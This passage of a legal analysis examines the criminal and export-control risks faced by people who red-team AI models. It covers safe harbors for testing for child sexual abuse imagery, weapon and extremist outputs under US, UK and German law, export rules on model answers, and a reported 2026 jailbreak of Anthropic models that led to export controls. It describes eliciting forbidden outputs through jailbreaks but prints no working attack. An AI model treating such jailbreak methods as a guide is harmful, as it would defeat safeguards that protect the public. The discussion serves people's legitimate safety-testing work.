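The quickest reforms were bans. In Hansard's *Topical Questions*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, listed an offense aimed at "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, and a requirement to take down intimate images within 48 hours. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that the affair sped up calls in Brussels for a similar ban.

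The Grok case supports a legal duty to test more strongly than it supports a legal defense for testers. Grok's maker could have used photographs of consenting volunteers to test whether the chatbot would undress adults. This test needs no special permission and might well have revealed much of the problem. The law was an obstacle only to testing for images of children.

### Federal and state law in the United States

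Mithani reported in September 2025 that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test models for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI has stated that such testing is illegal even with simulated material. OpenAI's statement is a little too broad, because federal law doesn't cover every simulated image, but testers can learn little from a lawful image about whether a model can produce illegal ones.

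In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and other companies nonetheless committed to safety principles from Thorn that include red teaming for such material. Anthropic told Mithani that its experts do some, but didn't describe how. Thorn has to wait for partners who are legally allowed to store and review the images to tell it how well its models perform. One of its engineers said that Thorn would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky.

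Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for this testing. Her model is the REPORT Act of 2024, a short law that gave the police more time to act by making companies keep their reports of child abuse images for a year. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent. She also considers three options that don't need Congress:

- The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" saying that it won't prosecute such tests, much as it did for security research in 2022.
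- The president could issue an executive order.
- The department could make private agreements with individual companies.

She points out that private agreements would not work for a whole industry. A letter or an order would last only until an administration withdrew it, and most federal child sexual abuse material offenses have no time limit for prosecution, so a tester could be charged decades later. The tester could argue that it would be unfair to punish someone for relying on an official promise, and courts sometimes accept that argument, but few people would want to depend on it.

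State exemptions such as the one in Arkansas do not remove the largest risk, which is federal prosecution. A state cannot authorize what Congress has made a crime, so federal prosecutors can still charge a tester in Arkansas over the same image. The tester's use of the internet will usually give them jurisdiction. A bill proposed in New York would have the same limit.

Unless Congress also overrode state law, a tester who met every condition of a federal safe harbor could still face charges in a state with no exemption.

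Congress could borrow the idea of approved vendors from the Safe Cloud Storage Act and pass a law protecting testing organizations that the government has approved in advance. This would bring the United States close to the British model.

### Objections and safeguards

Critics fear that offenders would pose as safety testers. This is a serious objection to a defense based only on purpose, since anyone caught with such images could claim to be doing research. It is a weaker objection to the British scheme, which requires testers to get the minister's authorization first. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting an American safe harbor to a company's employees and people under contract with it. Neither rule would stop an offender from getting a job with an authorized tester, so ministers would also need to require background checks and records of who ran each test.

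A second worry is that the tests create abusive images. An image based on a photograph of a real child could harm that child even if only testers see it, because someone has still sexualized her. The British Act doesn't distinguish such images from wholly fictional ones. Ministers could do so in the conditions, for instance by forbidding testers to upload photographs of real children. They could also require testers to stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails.

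The number of test images would probably be small compared with what offenders produce. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that the IWF found more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If a few hundred test images, promptly destroyed, led to a filter that blocked thousands, the testing would be easy to defend. However, nobody has published evidence of how much direct testing improves on the lawful substitutes, and gathering that evidence would require the legal permission that is in dispute.

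Test images could also leak. The UK Government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the wellbeing of researchers who have to look at the results. Someone who deliberately passed the images to outsiders would no longer be testing, so the defense should not cover her, and she could face the ordinary penalty for distributing them rather than the fine for carelessness. Testers could further reduce the risk of leaks by running the model on a computer with no internet connection and having software delete each image after classifying it.

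The proposed safeguards do least to answer the objection that they favor large companies. A large developer can afford the fees, secure rooms and lawyers that authorization may require, but a university research group may not be able to. Pfefferkorn's rule would be worse for independent testers, who could qualify only by working for or contracting with the company they wanted to examine. She has met politicians who oppose any safe harbor because they think it would help "Big Tech".

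The British Act allows ministers to authorize a body independent of the developers, and the IWF says it is ready to test. The Act limits fees to the government's costs, but it sets no criteria for choosing testers and gives rejected applicants no specific right of appeal. They could ask a court to review the decision, but the court would normally consider only whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether they deserved authorization.

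### The crowdworker and the academic under the British model

A crowdworker in England might have no defense even if ministers have made regulations and authorized the AI company that is paying for his work. Section 111 provides for defenses for "persons who are authorised", but it doesn't specify whether a company's authorization extends to its staff, its vendors or their workers. If the regulations don't extend it to the crowdworker, the company would have a defense for its part in the test, but he would have none for typing the prompts.

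He should therefore ask to see the authorization before he starts, check that it covers him by name or description, and learn its conditions. He saves every image to show that he did the work, and a condition on storage could easily forbid that. A vendor that pays by the task would then need another way to check his results, such as a log that records what the filter did without keeping the image.

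His client is American, and if he sends the images to the United States, the British defense would not protect either of them from federal charges of distributing or receiving them. The client would do better to keep the images in Britain and send only the failure rates to the United States. If he lives outside the United Kingdom, as he does in the original example, the British defense would protect him only against British charges, and he would still be subject to the law where he lives.

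The academic faces a different difficulty if she moves to a British university and wants to test an image generator without any connection to its developer. Nothing in the Act excludes her, but the government has spoken of developers and child protection organizations, not individual scholars. She would probably have a better chance of authorization if her university applied and offered a secure laboratory, ethical review and a named person responsible for the images. She should not begin while the application is pending, because a later authorization may not cover images she has already made.

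A developer that feared bad publicity could still refuse to let a researcher test its hosted service. She could instead join the developer's own authorized project, but the contract might give the developer a say in what she could publish.

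## Dangerous instructions, extremist material and other unlawful text

Text is rarely illegal in itself. The same account of how an explosive works can appear in a chemistry textbook, a court judgment or a terrorist manual, and historians of Nazism have to quote Nazi propaganda. Most laws on dangerous text therefore depend on what someone means to do with it and who receives it. This helps testers, who want a developer to fix a fault. The main exception is Britain, where a person can commit a crime by having certain information without a reasonable excuse.

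### Instructions and the First Amendment

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had advocated political violence. It held that a state may punish such advocacy only if it is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce that action. An academic who makes a chatbot write a racist manifesto and keeps it in a folder clearly meets neither condition. She could normally publish it too, because the First Amendment protects most hate speech.

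Instructions are harder to fit into this test, since a reader can use them without being persuaded of anything. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a man had hired James Perry to kill his ex-wife and disabled son, and Perry had used a book called *Hit Man* to help plan the murders. The victims' family sued the publisher for aiding and abetting. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* explains that the court ruled this way because it thought the book prepared people to commit crimes instead of teaching an abstract idea. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher had made the unusual concession that it intended to attract and assist criminals and knew they would use the book to plan murders. It later settled, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

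If the academic published working weapon instructions and someone used them, a victim's family might try to rely on *Rice*. She could answer that she had warned the developer first and had written for people who build safeguards. A tester who advertised the same instructions to would-be attackers would look much more like the publisher of *Hit Man*.

### Which element of section 842(p) a tester lacks

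The main federal offense on weapon instructions is 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces it to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Within hours of the attack, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. The Senate approved a ban that year, but Congress did not enact one until 1999, partly because of free speech concerns. In the meantime, the Justice Department reported that anyone could find such instructions in reference books or online. It advised Congress to punish people who spread them only if they intended or knew of a criminal use.

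Prosecutors must prove three things:

1. The accused taught or demonstrated something, or distributed information.
2. The subject was how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. The last category includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
3. The accused either intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knew that the person receiving it intended to use it for one.

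The maximum sentence is 20 years. A genuine tester lacks the third element at every stage, because she neither wants the violence herself nor knows that a particular recipient intends it. While she is only prompting a model, she also lacks the first element, because she is receiving information rather than distributing it. If she posts the answer on a public website, she distributes it, but a general awareness that some unknown reader may be dangerous does not satisfy the third element.

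A tester's chat logs could get her into legal trouble. Testers often pretend to have a harmful purpose to see how a model responds, so a log may contain a plan to hurt people in the tester's own words. If the company passes the log to the police, she will want a document written before the test that explains what she was doing.

### Having useful information in Britain

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* applies at an earlier stage, to anyone who collects or records information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, possesses a document containing it, or views such a document over the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years. In *R v AY* (2010), the Court of Appeal said that prosecutors in a possession case must prove that the document is likely to be of practical use to a terrorist, not just of general use to anyone. They must also prove that the accused knew he had the document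 and knew the nature of the information in it.

Section 58 does not require prosecutors to prove any sympathy for terrorism. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport in 2024, was also convicted under it of having an Al Qaeda manual. Jonathan Hall, the official reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, stresses in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) that the attack itself was not terrorism.

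Material that only encourages terrorism falls outside section 58, as the court held in *K v Regina* (2008). The section would therefore cover a chatbot's instructions for an attack, but not its extremist manifesto unless that also contained practical help. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) considers that the offense covers information obtained from generative AI, and that it could also cover possession of a model specially adapted to help plan attacks. If the student adapted her open-weight model in this way in Britain, possessing it might be illegal even before it answered any questions.

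Models also make mistakes, and a bomb recipe that could never work may not be of practical use to anybody. But red teamers often ask experts to check whether a dangerous answer is correct. An expert's confirmation makes the research valuable, and it also helps to prove the offense.

The accused has a defense if he had a reasonable excuse. Once he presents enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt. Since 2019 the Act has stated that a person has a reasonable excuse if he acted for the purposes of "carrying out work as a journalist" or "academic research". These are examples, so an engineer at an AI company can argue that safety testing is a reasonable excuse too, but a jury would have to agree.

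Section 58 doesn't define academic research. The term probably covers a university-approved course project, but a hobbyist who tests models at home would have a weaker defense. The legal article *(Un)reasonable excuses* argues that the offense is so broad that it needs a wider defense that recognizes self-education.

A person can also lose a reasonable excuse by giving up the purpose behind it. The defendant in *AY* had downloaded explosives manuals and videos in Sweden, where it was legal to have them. British prosecutors charged him with possessing them at the time of his arrest in the UK. He said he had once meant them to help Somalis defend themselves against an invasion, but had since abandoned the idea. The Court of Appeal let him put his original purpose to the jury, as it said a genuine research student writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare would do. It added that if he had abandoned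 that purpose, the jury would have to consider whether he still had a reasonable excuse on the day of his arrest.

If the American academic finishes her study and flies to a London conference with the weapon instructions still on her laptop, she needs an excuse for having them in London. Police at British ports can examine travelers and their devices without suspecting them of anything.

A researcher is unlikely to resemble the people prosecutors usually charge. Hall counts 86 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offenses in England and Wales in 2024. The main charge concerned terrorist manuals in 8 cases and terrorist publications in 14. His summary of the cases about instructions and propaganda describes neo-Nazi, Islamic State and similar material, and mentions no AI testers. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to a section 58 prosecution, which gives a researcher's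 lawyer a chance to explain the work before any charge.

### Extremist propaganda in Britain and Germany

Section 2 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offense to distribute a terrorist publication, send its contents electronically or keep it with a view to doing so. A publication is a terrorist publication if a reasonable person is likely to understand it as encouragement to commit terrorism. It is also one if it is likely to be useful to terrorists and at least some of its readers are likely to understand that it was provided mainly for that purpose. The accused must have intended to encourage or assist terrorism, or have been reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

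A court has to consider the whole publication and the circumstances in which the accused shared it. The Home Office's *The Terrorism Act 2006* (2006), a circular to police chiefs, makes a similar point about the related offense of encouraging terrorism, noting that people understand an academic thesis differently from an inflammatory pamphlet. A paper that quotes a few lines of AI-written propaganda to show what a filter missed should be safe. A public dataset of several thousand such posts is riskier, especially if a reader can download it without the paper that explains it.

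A researcher who did not intend to encourage terrorism has another defense. She must show that the material did not express her views or have her endorsement, and that this was clear in the circumstances. The defense applies only to material that encourages terrorism, so it would not cover instructions useful to terrorists.

Hall concludes that a private conversation with a chatbot cannot break the laws on encouraging terrorism or spreading terrorist publications, however inflammatory the prompts, because no other person sees the result. He is less sure about chatbots that post publicly, but thinks prosecutors would struggle to convict the user because the user cannot predict what the chatbot will write. This argument is weaker for red teamers, who may know from earlier trials that a jailbreak nearly always works. Testers would be safer avoiding chatbots that reply in public, as Grok does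 on X.

Britain's laws on stirring up racial hatred also apply mainly to people who publish or distribute material, or who hold it in order to do so. The government has agreed to consider a new offense for people who create and spread chatbots specially trained for terrorism. Hall had recommended basing the offense on stirring up hatred, because it would be hard to prove that a chatbot was designed to produce the narrow range of content that terrorism law prohibits. He also warned that one possible version would be broad enough to catch people experimenting with a chatbot for satire. That version would also catch researchers who fine-tune models to write propaganda, unless Parliament exempted them.

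Germany's criminal code prohibits spreading propaganda for banned organizations such as the Nazi party, using their symbols in public, inciting hatred against ethnic or religious groups, and publicly denying the Holocaust. It generally punishes people who spread the material, or who make or store it for that purpose. Someone who elicits Nazi propaganda in a private chat and never passes it on would not usually commit an offense. Most of these rules also exempt material that serves research, teaching, art or news reporting.

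Germany also punishes people who give others access to instructions for serious violence, if they intend to encourage that violence or act in circumstances likely to encourage it. Obtaining instructions for a serious attack on the state is an offense only if the person intends to carry one out. A tester who saves a model's attack plan therefore faces less legal risk in Germany than in the UK.

### From prompting to publishing

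A typical study involves four acts, and the legal risk changes with each. For weapon instructions, the main offenses apply as follows:

| What the academic does | United States, section 842(p) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model | No offense, because she distributes nothing | Section 58 applies if she sees or records useful instructions without a reasonable excuse |
| Stores the output | No offense | Section 58 applies for as long as she keeps it, so her excuse must last as long |
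| Shares it with the developer | She distributes it, but without criminal intent | Section 2 is unlikely to apply, but British staff who receive it need their own excuse |
| Publishes it | An offense only if she intends violence or knows that a recipient does | Section 2 may apply if she is reckless and readers see the text as meant to help terrorists |

In the United States, a researcher does not need a written protocol to make her study legal. A protocol is mainly useful as evidence. If it is dated, it can show why she typed threats into a chatbot, why she needed real answers instead of a count of refusals, and who was going to see them. It helps only if she follows it. If she promised in the protocol to delete every answer and police then found copies on her phone, a prosecutor would use that against her.

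A protocol is more important in Britain, because it supports the excuse her defense depends on. Ideally, her university would approve it before she begins, and it would set a date for deleting the instructions or reviewing whether she still needs them. Without a protocol, she can still say that she was doing academic research, and her emails and draft paper may support this, but she would be explaining herself after an arrest. Hall describes how prosecutors use extremist files on a suspect's devices, which they call "mindset material", as evidence of the suspect's beliefs. A folder of elicited propaganda with no research plan beside it could easily give the wrong impression of hers.

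A researcher who reports the flaw also tells the company that she broke its terms. She can reduce the legal risk by describing the problem first and asking whether the safety team wants the full output. This also keeps weapon instructions out of a general inbox, where people with no reason to have them may read them.

If the researcher publishes the instructions in full, she probably commits no offense under section 842(p), but she risks a lawsuit like *Rice* and may breach export controls. In Britain, her motive and the scholarly setting would be a good answer to a charge under section 2, though a prosecutor might argue that she was reckless because she could have made the same point without the instructions. Her British readers would need a reasonable excuse for downloading the paper.

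A researcher avoids nearly all of this legal exposure if she reports the success rate and the category of content but leaves out the instructions. She has to apply the same redactions to the appendix and any code or data she releases. If she removes the answers but publishes prompts that reliably produce them, readers can generate the instructions themselves.

In Britain, publishing the prompts carries a separate legal risk. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting an offense that she believes someone will commit, even if nobody does. Hall notes that this applies to section 58 offenses and gives the example of someone who creates a model designed to write bomb manuals. Prosecutors could try to extend the argument to a researcher who publishes a jailbreak. They would have to prove she believed someone would use it to commit an offense, and she would have a defense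 if she had acted reasonably, for instance by waiting until the developer had fixed the flaw.

### Malicious code, personal data and defamation

American law does not generally prohibit writing malicious code. A tester who elicits it and runs it only on her own isolated machine is unlikely to violate the CFAA, but she could violate it by releasing code that damages other people's computers. In Britain, such code can be an "article" under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, and her liability depends mainly on how she intends or expects people to use it. Germany bans software made for certain computer crimes, but its Constitutional Court held in 2009 that a tool does not fall under the ban merely because criminals could also use it.

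Testers sometimes try to make a model output personal details it memorized in training. Under British and EU data protection law, a researcher who saves such details must generally keep them secure and have a lawful basis for using them, although some rules are looser for research. She can avoid much of the burden of these duties by asking for information about herself or volunteers.

In Britain, it is an offense to re-identify people in anonymized data without the consent of the organization responsible for it. But the Data Protection Act 2018 gives a defense to someone who does so to test the anonymization, means no harm, reasonably believes the test is in the public interest and promptly reports the result. The defense does not cover other personal data that a tester extracts from a chatbot.

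Questions about soldiers, intelligence officers and police officers carry more legal risk. Section 58A of the *Terrorism Act 2000* covers anyone who "elicits or attempts to elicit" information about such people that is likely to be useful to a terrorist. The text in Better Regulation's *Offences relating to information about members of armed forces etc* includes a defense of reasonable excuse. It is unclear whether the section covers eliciting information from a machine. If it does, the model's refusal would not protect the tester, because an attempt is enough.

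A false and damaging statement about a real person becomes defamatory only when someone communicates it to a third party. A researcher who makes a chatbot accuse a politician of a crime does not defame anyone if only she sees the answer. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false accusation that ChatGPT made in an answer to a journalist, partly because the journalist had not believed it. If the researcher prints the accusation in her paper, she publishes it herself. She should say plainly that it is false or, better, leave out the politician's name.

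## Export controls and nuclear secrecy

An American tester can break export law without intending harm or sending anything abroad. If she shows a Canadian colleague in the next office a model's detailed, unpublished method for producing a dangerous pathogen, US law may treat that as an export to Canada. Export controls apply to technical information, so they matter mainly for tests involving weapons, advanced hardware and some kinds of hacking. Extremist manifestos and sexual images may be illegal for other reasons, but they aren't this kind of technical information.

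### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items.

Under the EAR, "technology" is information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It is controlled if the rules require a license to send it to a particular country or person. The ITAR equivalent, "technical data", is information required to design, develop, produce or operate a listed military item.

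According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, exports include sending or taking technology out of the United States in any manner and releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. A conversation or a glance at a screen can be a release if it reveals the technology. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so letting a colleague with a green card read an AI's answer is not a deemed export.

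Under the EAR, a deemed export goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the ITAR, the export goes to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. A deemed export to a Canadian citizen who was born a Chinese citizen therefore goes to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

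A willful violation of either set of rules carries up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose civil penalties on people who did not know they were breaking the rules.

### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR do not apply to most published technology. Technology counts as published if anyone can obtain it, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website, and pass it on without restriction. Submitting a manuscript to a journal also counts as publishing if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance. The ITAR similarly exclude information in the "public domain", but only if it is available through certain channels.

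Both sets of rules also exclude fundamental research. Under the EAR, this is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The ITAR exclusion generally covers only research at accredited American universities, so an independent laboratory can't rely on it.

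A researcher who tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement will usually fall outside the exclusion. A sponsor may check her draft for its own confidential information, but if it can withhold her findings, they no longer count as intended for publication. The findings qualify again if the restrictions end. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so a company may need a license to give a foreign researcher its confidential technical files to work from.

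The academic plans to publish her success rate and leave out the weapon instructions, which is the safest course under the criminal law on instructions. But the instructions may then lose the EAR's research exclusion, because she does not intend to publish them. Under a note in the EAR, technology that a researcher decides to keep restricted becomes subject to the regulations. She can still share the success rate with anyone, and the instructions remain outside the EAR if somebody else has already published them.

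If she posted the instructions on a public website, they would count as published, whereas emailing them to one foreign colleague might require a license. She would be unwise to use this as a loophole, because the State Department has taken the position that people need its approval before they put ITAR technical data into the public domain, and because publication carries the other legal risks described above.

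### Whether a model's answer can be controlled technology

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it can, because the definitions depend on what the information is and not on who or what produced it. For a particular answer to be an export, four things would have to be true:

1. The answer is specific enough to be technical information.
2. It is required for an item on a control list.
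3. It is not already public.
4. Someone sends it abroad or releases it to a foreign person.

The best evidence for the first comes from the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a former government specialist in classifying military items. They questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model gave at least one answer that would probably qualify as technical data, without any jailbreaks. However, nobody built anything to check that the answers worked. The institute also withheld the categories to avoid guiding people to the same material, so outsiders can't check its judgments.

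The second condition excludes much of what chatbots write about science. Under the international standard, as SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains, technology is controlled only if an item needs it to reach the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the control list. General advice on growing bacteria probably fails this test, because it is just as useful for brewing as for a weapons program. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reads the rules more broadly, as arguably covering any output necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The statute uses the word "necessary", but the EAR use "required", as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

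The third condition is the hardest to judge. Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers repeat published information. Just Security argues that replying to one user is not publication, which is correct but doesn't matter if the same information is already in a textbook. It also argues that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contained, but the regulations don't specify when a combination of public facts becomes new technology. Red teamers often want to know how much a model adds to what people can look up themselves, and the more it adds, the harder it is to claim that the answer was already public.

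The fourth condition depends on who is present. If an American tests an American-hosted model alone in her Ohio office, no foreign person receives anything. If she pastes confidential technical details into a chatbot hosted in China, she has sent them abroad before it replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release, so a foreign colleague who could have asked the same question but didn't has received nothing.

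### Developer, prompter or sender

If a foreign tester jailbreaks an American chatbot and obtains controlled technology, the company is the most defensible choice of exporter, a Just Security article argues, because it deployed the model and decides who can use it. The article reasons that the tester can't be the exporter because she is the recipient. The fact that she tricked the model would not automatically shield the company from civil liability.

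A researcher who jailbreaks a model may still be liable under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They require authorization for any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person", through the use of "access information" or otherwise. Access information includes passwords and decryption keys. A jailbreak is not obviously access information, but "or otherwise" is broad. The government could argue that the researcher caused the release to herself, and it could also pursue the AI company. It does not appear to have tried this argument against anyone over a jailbreak.

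The law is much clearer for someone who passes an answer on. A tester who emails a controlled answer to a colleague abroad is an exporter, just like an engineer who emails controlled drawings to an overseas factory. The company's permission to run the test doesn't authorize the email unless the company also has a license that covers it.

A student who runs an open-weight model on her own computer has no company deploying it for her. If she is American and the outputs stay on her hard drive in the United States, she exports nothing. If she is a foreign student in America, she may be the only person who could have released the technology to herself. The Export Administration Regulations exclude information taught in a university's catalog courses and teaching laboratories, but it isn't clear that this covers something a model wrote for a course project.

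### Biological and chemical weapon tests

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that many leading specialists in biological weapons are not American. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover unpublished information on producing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover biological and chemical agents designed or modified for military use.

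Evaluators write questions and reference answers, save the model's responses and report on them. Controlled information can appear at any of these stages, even before the model answers. One round of testing may need several authorizations from two departments. Each authorization can take a month or more, while companies try to finish evaluations in weeks. Both departments can issue authorizations that last for years, but these must name the foreign recipients.

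Suppose the academic obtains an unpublished weapon method that meets the first three conditions. Depending on its subject, either the EAR or the ITAR will normally apply:

| Who reads the method | If the EAR apply | If the ITAR apply |
|---|---|---|
| An American colleague in her laboratory | No export | No export |
| A Canadian colleague in her laboratory | Deemed export to Canada, often without a license | Authorization needed |
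| A Chinese doctoral student in her laboratory | Deemed export to China, usually needing a license | Authorization needed, and normally refused |
| A British co-author in London | Export to the UK, often without a license | Authorization needed |

The EAR are less strict for the Canadian and British colleagues because their countries belong to the Australia Group, whose members cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR also have some exemptions for close allies, but none that cover controlled information on biological agents.

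The academic could let only the Americans on her team read the raw answers and give everyone else the scores. Companies and universities often do this through a technology control plan, which includes activity logs, access limits and staff training. The project may lose its best expert as a result. A university that excludes people by nationality more widely than the export rules require could also be discriminating unlawfully.

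A researcher who flies to London with the elicited instructions on her laptop has exported them, even if nobody looks at them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) make an exception for unclassified technology protected by end-to-end encryption that meets certain standards. She should get advice on whether the exception applies before she travels, or leave the file at home.

A separate EAR rule forbids Americans anywhere in the world to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule should not apply to genuine safety tests, but they want BIS to say so explicitly. They also propose narrow exceptions for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records and share results only with people from low-risk countries. They report that OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general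 authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The government does not appear to have granted any.

Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the present rules. Developers have a good reason to test a model before making it public, because they could be liable if it gives controlled information to foreign users. A narrow exception for testing would preserve that incentive, whereas exempting all model outputs would remove it.

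The crowdworker tests an image generator for sexual images, so these rules hardly affect him. If the vendor moved him to chemical weapon prompts, the model's answers might be exports from the United States to his country. The client's confidential grading guide would more clearly be an export, because someone would have sent it to him deliberately. American technology remains subject to the EAR abroad, so forwarding the guide to the vendor's office in a third country could be a reexport, which may need its own license. A worker paid by the task can't be expected to work this out, so the client should get any license needed or give the task to someone else.

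### The 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the Commerce Department to impose export controls on two AI models. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass safeguards on Anthropic's models and reach their hacking capabilities. On June 12 the department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

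The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein suggests that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem. The facts are disputed. Hoefer reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that Anthropic considered the episode a narrow misunderstanding, and that a security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research. The department exempted some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, according to Mayer Brown and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

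The legal basis for the order was weak. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a chatbot user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

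The government might reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But people can also reverse-engineer a program's machine-readable object code, and the EAR expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on June 23. The department lifted the order a week later, so a judge may never rule on the question.

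The order applied to the models, not to particular answers, and the government is not known to have accused the researchers of exporting anything. But for more than two weeks, foreign researchers could not lawfully use either model without a license, and once Anthropic switched the models off, Americans could not use them either.

The US export control list no longer has a specific entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of some advanced models to the list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and noted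 that nobody had ever enforced it.

The government can still send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, or use its general controls on exports for weapons programs. The November rule mainly concerns chips and data centers. No rule, official guidance or penalty published in 2026 appears to treat a model's individual answers as exports, so testers can rely only on the general definitions.

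### Intrusion software and the exception for reporting flaws

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem a decade earlier. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control exports of tools for making, delivering or operating "intrusion software". Roughly, this is software that gets past a device's protections to extract data or change how the device runs. The members worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

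When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a license to tell a foreign colleague about a security flaw. The Wassenaar members narrowed the controls in 2017, and a revised American rule took effect in 2022. Its controls on technology do not apply to cyberattack response or vulnerability disclosure. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw and reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to get it fixed.

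An ordinary jailbreak prompt is probably not intrusion software, because the definition concerns protections that keep a device's code running safely. A tester who gets a model to build a complete hacking platform is more likely to have a controlled item. The exception would cover reporting the underlying flaw to a foreign software company, but not selling the platform to a foreign government.

The government could write a similar exception for AI that covers people who send a forbidden answer to the developer so that it can repair the model. Weapon instructions still work after that repair, unlike a description of a software flaw, which becomes much less dangerous once users install the fix. The exception might therefore cover the prompts, the scores and only as much of the answer as the developer needs.

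### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified without an official having to decide, whereas other government information normally becomes classified through an official's decision.

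Read literally, the definition covers a weapon design that a physicist works out at home without seeing a government document. It would also cover a correct design that a chatbot wrote.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for life. If she only has reason to believe it will have that effect, the maximum is 10 years. Acquiring the data is an offense under the Act only if she has the harmful intent. A tester who merely receives an answer would therefore have a good defense, but she could be prosecuted if she published it or emailed it to colleagues abroad.

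In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government applied the definition to someone who had no access to classified documents. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the First Amendment protected it.

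The judge granted a preliminary injunction. He found that the article contained ideas that were not public and could help another country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let someone build one in a basement. He considered a mistaken ruling that could lead to nuclear war worse than a temporary restriction on the press. In September 1979, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article.

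No appeals court has decided whether the government can suppress nuclear information that a private person has worked out alone. A language model that assembles an answer from public sources does something close to what Howard Morland did for his 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, so a tester could use the magazine's arguments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that the First Amendment may give model outputs some protection. But a judge blocked Morland's article for six months, and a graduate student is unlikely to want to litigate the question.

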